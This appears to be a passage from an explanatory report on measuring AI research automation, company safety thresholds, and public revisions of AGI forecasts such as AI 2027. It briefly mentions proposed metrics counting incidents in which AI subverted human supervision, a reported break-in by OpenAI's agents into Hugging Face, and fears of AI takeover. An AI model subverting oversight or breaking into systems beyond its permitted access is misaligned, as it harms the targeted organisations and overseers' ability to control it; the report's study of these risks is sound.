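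The CRUX team also noticed why earlier experiments of this kind had divided people. A researcher at Anthropic had Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. Agents at the software company Cursor built a web browser with more than a million lines of code. Some people were amazed that AI could work productively for so long, while others complained that the software was poor. Both groups were right, because nobody had said beforehand whether the experiments were measuring how long AI could work productively or how good the software was.

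### Fourteen measures of automated research

Alan Chan, first author on the September paper about intelligence explosions, had also worked on a more detailed list of indicators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, some for how much research AI does and others for how that affects AI progress and people's ability to supervise it.

| Question | Examples of the proposed metrics |
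|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Tests of research skills; randomised trials that compare people with AI |
| How much does it already do? | Surveys of staff; how researchers spend their time; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| How is the company changing? | Number of researchers; uses of computing power; share of spending that goes on capital |
| Can people keep up? | Reviews of how well supervision worked; incidents in which AI subverted it; lists of what AI has permission to do |

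The last row adds the most to the workshop's list. An invented example shows why measuring the amount of automation isn't enough. Suppose AI writes 1,000 changes to a company's software each week, 1% contain a serious error, and people check every change and catch nine errors in ten. One error a week gets through. If AI then writes 10,000 changes a week and the same people can check only a tenth of them, they still catch nine errors, but 91 get through. Even if the AI's error rate also halves, about 45 get through, so the company is in much more danger than it was with the less reliable AI.

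Companies could easily collect some of these figures, such as the number of researchers. Others are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments receive them in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

*AI #196* reports that OpenAI has since proposed a different measure, perplexity, for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. It doesn't depend on a list of tasks that can run out, so it should last longer than a benchmark. But it is even further removed from anything people fear, and companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text for the results to be comparable.

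### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to look beyond the companies' own accounts by spending 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research.

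Readers cannot check that second figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calls the secrecy irresponsible. It also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that does not rule out every other kind of spending.

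*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump. The faster trend becomes clear when the models that Anthropic had built but not released are included. Some of Field's interviewees had expected this situation, in which public tests lag behind what companies use themselves.

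Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could be consistent with progress that is only twice as fast. Suppose better algorithms and growing computing power contribute equally to progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Under slightly different assumptions, the figure is four times. Cotra adds an allowance for the easy ideas having already been found and arrives at about ten times.

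The match with the staff's 12 is suggestive, but the 12 comes from interviews and informal polls on a messaging app, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. Her calculation is more useful as a warning to anyone who sets thresholds, because AI may make a company's researchers ten times as productive while only doubling its rate of progress.

### Thresholds with a promise attached

The large AI companies have tied some indicators to commitments. Their published safety frameworks list dangerous abilities and what the company will do when a model has them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

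OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for its models rose from High to Critical in about seven months. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* of February 2026 treated that model as High as a precaution. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, was Critical, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

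The threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did, and the company applied it before it was sure that the threshold had been met. But OpenAI promised only adequate safeguards, and it decides whether they are adequate, so a "Critical" rating does not guarantee that a model will stay in the laboratory.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for the automation of AI research. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, a model crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if this is plausibly due to AI. Rodriguez explains that by the time a model crosses the threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

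In August Anthropic reported that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

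METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about the indicator, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in the AI debate. Their disagreement is easy to understand because the threshold is 2 and METR's estimate from the index is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value is about as likely to be above the threshold as below it. The rule's wording also leaves room for disagreement about what Anthropic should "expect", what is "plausibly" due to AI, and which earlier period was the fastest. A better rule would cover the case where the interval includes the threshold. Since this threshold is meant as an early warning and its main consequence is better security, the sensible default in that case is to treat it as crossed.

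### Learning or retreat

Companies also change their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The reason for such a change is competition. If one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may get the same dangerous systems a few months later from less careful companies. The cost-loss rule gives this argument some support. In the earlier example, a £20 million precaution against a £1 billion loss gave a cut-off of 2%. If pausing alone averts only a tenth of the loss, the cut-off rises to 20%, so someone could reasonably decide against pausing alone even if their estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Consistent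 with this reasoning, Anthropic's chief executive later publicly called for all the leading companies to slow down together.

Critics reasonably reply that Anthropic had competitors when it made the original pledge, and that anyone could foresee that pausing would be hardest in a close race. A pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is hard. If Anthropic always expected to drop the pledge in a close race, it should have said so at the start. The new condition also works badly if every company adopts it. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so none pauses, which is when companies are most likely to cut corners. Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

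Some revisions are justified. When METR stopped trusting its chart above 16 hours, it had learned something about the measuring instrument, and its warning applied equally to reassuring and alarming results. A threshold can also turn out to be in the wrong place, as one of Field's interviewees expected, and keeping it there protects nobody. A revision looks like retreat if the only thing that has changed is how hard the promise would be to keep. It looks like learning if the reason concerns the link between the indicator and the danger, if the company announces it before its next model comes near the threshold, and if the same reasoning could have made the rule stricter.

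By that standard, the February rewrite was mostly a retreat, though perhaps a justified one. Nothing about the danger or its measurement had made the old pledge obsolete, and outsiders lost the assurance that Anthropic would stop on reaching its thresholds. In return, the new policy relies on published risk reports, which give outsiders a better view of how close the company is to those thresholds. The August report, for example, gave METR something to challenge.

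A company that revises a threshold could make its motives easier to judge by applying the old threshold alongside the new one for a year or two. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain publicly why the old response is no longer necessary.

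## Urgency and revision: forecasts changed in public

Forecasters who change a date in public face much the same suspicion as companies that change a threshold. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later moved their own dates back, then brought them forward again, and in November 2026 they returned to 2027. They explained each change, so outsiders can examine their reasons.

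### Two milestones

Daniel Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His co-author Eli Lifland is a superforecaster. Their forecasts cover two milestones that readers easily confuse. An "automated coder" is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. They use "AGI" to mean an AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

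The table gives each author's median forecast, the date by which they saw a 50% chance of the milestone arriving. The figures come from Asterisk and two AI Futures Project posts, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast made in | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | AGI: Larsen | Automated coder: Kokotajlo | Automated coder: Lifland |
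|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 | | |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 | | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier | | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The median forecasts for AGI moved later during 2025, and in the spring of 2026 the forecasts for both milestones moved to earlier dates. Lifland's 2035 and mid-2030 dates are for different milestones, so the gap between them does not mean he brought a forecast forward by more than four years.

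The forecasts moved later partly because of findings about AI and partly because the forecasters changed their own methods. In July 2025 Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 after the group corrected its forecasting model and METR found that AI tools had slowed programmers down in a trial. A new model then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes this largely to the authors now expecting less help from AI in the years before it could do all the coding.

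In April 2026 they cited faster growth in METR's time horizons, the results of new models and the rapid spread of coding agents. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or roughly six months at his rate of one doubling every four months. This part of the revision rests on his impression of the model, which others can't check as they can a measured time horizon.

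### The return to 2027

By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on revenue and another based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift stood at 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those guesses, the excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

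The date depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study. If that is right, the excess has to grow 475-fold, and the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. He was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all of them, and the authors admit in the post that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

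The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected a third milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

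They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They said openly that the model had been wrong and looked for the fault, but reached no firm conclusion.

It is less clear that the evidence justified so large a revision. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3x to 3x, and Anthropic had removed the most informative evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released richer data about its own models the same month and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Both results could be right,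 since the companies differ, but a forecaster who relied mainly on one should probably reverse part of the revision after seeing the other.

### Marking their own work

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's scenario with events and estimates that quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. The best score on a popular set of programming problems was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

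In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until December 2027. Its authors expected a later date, around mid-2028, because they thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

The 65% figure depended on several choices. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, but computing power would have made up nearly half of that average, with seven of the 15 predictions. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in the model's central forecast, or 66% of the pace in the originally published graph, which contained an error. Uplift scored low mostly because AI Futures Project had revised its estimate of past uplift. The group explained in reply to a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had once believed for early 2025.

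By August the authors put the pace at 70 to 90%. Their least accurate forecast was of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader replied that the authors mostly met people who were already excited or worried about AI. One of the authors agreed that outsiders with no other information should trust the measure chosen in advance over the authors' impressions. This is a good rule for anyone who grades their own forecasts, since a measure that gives an unwelcome result tends to look badly chosen afterwards.

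### Later dates as retraction, earlier dates as panic

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the forecast's mode, the single most likely year. In January 2026 newspapers compared it with the new model's dates and reported a long delay. The Croatian site tportal asked in a headline, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following the Guardian, reported that the forecasters had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The forecasters objected that several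 articles had compared a mode with a median, and had attributed to Kokotajlo the website's default results, which used Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030.

The authors share the blame. They put a year in the title and did not add a note to the website explaining that it was only the most likely year until more than seven months after publication. They also concede that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

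Some commentators drew more careful conclusions. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's work on cyberattacks, said many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's performance is, and that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, 一色 (2026), who edits a technical site in Japan, said he had found the original scenario close to fortune-telling, but he recommended the new version as material for a thought experiment, to be neither accepted whole nor ignored.

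November's earlier dates met the opposite complaint. Mother Jones described a small community in which worry had turned to panic within weeks. It quoted Christiano, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The article called this an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi called the earlier dates a step in the right direction, but thought many people were only correcting a failure to update months before. He asked whether they had really needed METR to tell them what the companies were already saying about their own pace. He also worried that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027, and he put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving that year at somewhat under 50%.

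### Updating or drifting

A median date can move later even when a forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose someone always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year. Their median is then about six and a half years away, and it stays that far away until AGI arrives. Between April and November 2025, this effect could have added about seven months to the authors' medians. The medians moved by two to four years, so the authors must have changed their views of the technology or of their model.

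A long series of revisions in one direction is more suspicious. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. If each revision were equally likely to make the date earlier or later, five in a row would all make it earlier about one time in 32. He had been discounting short timelines because he thought the field attracted people who believed in them, and judging by his later forecasts, he discounted them too much. Since then he has revised his forecast in both directions, as a forecaster who responds to evidence usually should.

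In 2025 the authors moved their forecast dates later and published the change, even though it made their case less urgent. This also counts in their favour, because they campaign as well as forecast. They have published a plan for slowing AI down, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a formal test for drift. If a person updates by Bayes' rule, the squared changes in their probability should on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, up to 60% and back to 30% again. The squared changes add up to 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, but uncertainty has not fallen, because it is 0.21 at both the start and the end. One such record could be bad luck, but the same pattern across many questions would show that the forecaster overreacts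 to news. A total that was consistently too small would show that they react too little.

The test requires repeated probability estimates for the same event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, and the medians that newspapers quote don't provide them. The estimates must also rest on the same assumptions. Until August 2026, some *AI 2027* forecasters were predicting what would actually happen, while others assumed that nobody would slow AI down. They have since agreed to make that assumption, so their earlier and later dates are not strictly comparable.

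Some changes in forecasts are just noise. A forecaster who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely, found them near Lifland's, and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". If a person's answer can shift by a year after an afternoon of thought, readers can learn very little from a published revision of a few months.

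Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed for years while working on the same model. Their medians for AGI were eleven years apart in January 2024, three years apart in April 2025 and four in January 2026. One member of the group attributed the biggest remaining difference about the automated coder, outside the model's inputs, to ["vibes"]. Progress in coding agents felt faster to Kokotajlo. When a reader pointed out in August that the two were no longer converging, an author replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst". METR's report then brought the whole group to the same year for the superhuman researcher within a week, although years of discussion had not produced such agreement on AGI.

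Other groups give very different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the medians in July were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one.

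Much of this spread comes from different definitions of AGI. The panel's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus's weaker definition only requires a system to pass a fixed set of tests, while its stronger one also requires it to assemble a model car. But the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

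### Waiting for an alarm

Governments have to decide whether to act while forecasters are still revising their dates. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late for some measures to work. The dilemma is worst when AI abilities arrive in sudden jumps. As a partial solution, the report mentions preparing responses now and letting new evidence of risk trigger them, like the conditional commitment between A and B.

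Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued that evidence would never trigger a general response. It starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributed this to fear of looking foolish, and argued that a fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought AGI would have no equivalent. Until very late, each advance would look like one more product, and respected experts would still call AGI distant. He concluded that anyone waiting for an agreed signal would wait until it was too late.

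Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that real alarms do not work quite like this. People know most alarms are false but leave anyway, partly because an alarm lets them go without seeming frightened. An open letter, a survey of experts or a colleague who says plainly that they are worried can also let people act without seeming frightened. People have also acted against dangers like ozone loss without any single alarm. She sees the practical task as making it easier for people to act on what they already suspect.

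The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better, though not perfectly. No single signal changed everyone's mind. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, one reader of the August update thought that governments and AI company staff had taken the break-in seriously, while most of the public had missed it or dismissed it as hype. METR's report changed the minds of many people who already followed the subject, and Zvi's complaint suggests that some of them had been waiting for permission to do so. But they may have had a better reason. AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, so outside confirmation is evidence even when it repeats what the companies have said.

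Forecasters who warn early and loudly because no alarm will ever be clear enough can lose credibility. For example, a listener might think a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or an alarmist. A careful forecaster would warn of 80% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones, and an alarmist would warn of everything. The first warning multiplies the listener's odds that the danger is real by 0.9 / 0.55, or about 1.6. If it proves false, the chance that the forecaster is careful drops to 9%, and their next warning multiplies the odds by only 1.07, so it has almost no influence.

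The loss is much smaller if the forecaster had said "10%". They gave a 90% chance that nothing would happen, so when nothing does, the listener has little reason to think less of them.

### Tornadoes, icy roads and unemployment figures

Studies of weather warnings offer some evidence on false alarms. In a 2009 paper on American tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that, other things being equal, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. The likely reason is that people had learned to ignore the warnings.

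A later study casts doubt on that reason. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed over 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and reported in 2019 that people's beliefs about the local rate of false alarms were unrelated to the actual rate. People who thought more warnings were false alarms were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. But the survey recorded what people said they would do, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries.

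In a study published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. Volunteers repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. A high rate of false alarms made them less likely to follow the advice and led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. Forecasters who worry about crying wolf may therefore gain more by giving probabilities than by issuing slightly fewer warnings.

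Scientists sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust them. In a 2020 paper, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Adding a numerical range lowered their trust in the figures and in the source only slightly. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more.

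These findings apply well to the intermediate forecasts about AI, which can be checked one after another, like weather forecasts. Readers can rate Kokotajlo's forecasting lower if no automated coder has arrived by 2029, and higher if one arrives in 2027.

These findings carry over poorly to extinction. A tornado forecaster can regain trust after three false alarms by getting the fourth warning right, but nobody would survive to credit a correct forecast of human extinction. Each year people survive will look like another false alarm, so a public that judges forecasters by past warnings can only lose trust in them. It should lose very little, since any given year will probably pass without extinction even if the estimated risk is fairly high. The experiments on uncertainty also used numbers that came from measurement. The error in an unemployment rate has a known source, while a p(doom) of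 10 to 20% is a judgement about something that has never happened. Readers might reasonably trust it less, however honestly its author describes the range.

### An old number reaches a new audience

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then backed him publicly. He estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control.

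The number was similar to ones Hinton, Musk and Amodei had given for years, so people who already knew those estimates had little reason to change their own. Everyone else learned that people building the technology meant what they said. Coxon's resignation made this more believable, because leaving a job is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement.

Many people quickly took Hubinger's post for a blunder, or for marketing by a company that was weeks from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Both explanations are guesses about his motives, and neither helps show whether 10% is too high.

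Axios attributed the alarm to a difference in usage. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outside it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The public's reading is partly right, because a person who is very uncertain and settles on 10% should still make decisions as if the risk were 10%. But Hubinger gave the number without an argument about what to do, and the  audience took one from air travel, where a passenger can simply refuse to board. A country that stops building AI has to consider whether others will carry on and what it loses by stopping.

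Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for his colleagues on AI's dangers. Someone could share Hubinger's risk estimate and oppose the ban, or put the risk at 2% and support it.

### Stating the estimate and the case for action separately

An obvious remedy is for experts to state their risk estimates separately from their proposals. Hubinger could have written that he puts the risk at over 10%, that he would want stronger outside audits even if it were 1%, and that he would support a halt only above some higher figure. Readers would then know which of his proposals depend on his estimate. None of the experiments on trust tested this kind of statement, so the case for it rests on reasoning and a few examples.

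Under the cost-loss rule, separating the two statements works well for measures that are worthwhile even when the risk is low. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10% and supports both audits, which they think worthwhile above 1%, and a pause, which they think worthwhile above 5%. If new evidence lowers their estimate to 4%, they can announce it and consistently keep campaigning for audits, but they have to stop campaigning for the pause. An expert whose main cause is a measure that is worthwhile only at a higher risk will therefore still be tempted to keep their estimate above the cut-off.

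The January 2026 explanation of *AI 2027*'s later dates tried a similar approach. It listed what had not changed since publication: AGI might come soon, so people should prepare, and nobody could confidently name the year. That argument is as good with a median of 2030 as with one of 2028. But the explanation did little to correct the headlines, which had already reported the revision as a postponement of the apocalypse.

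In their November post, they write that *if* the superhuman researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause AI development or slow it substantially. Tying the demand to a date is riskier for them, since they will have to soften the demand if the date slips to 2030. They have not said how far it would have to slip before they did.
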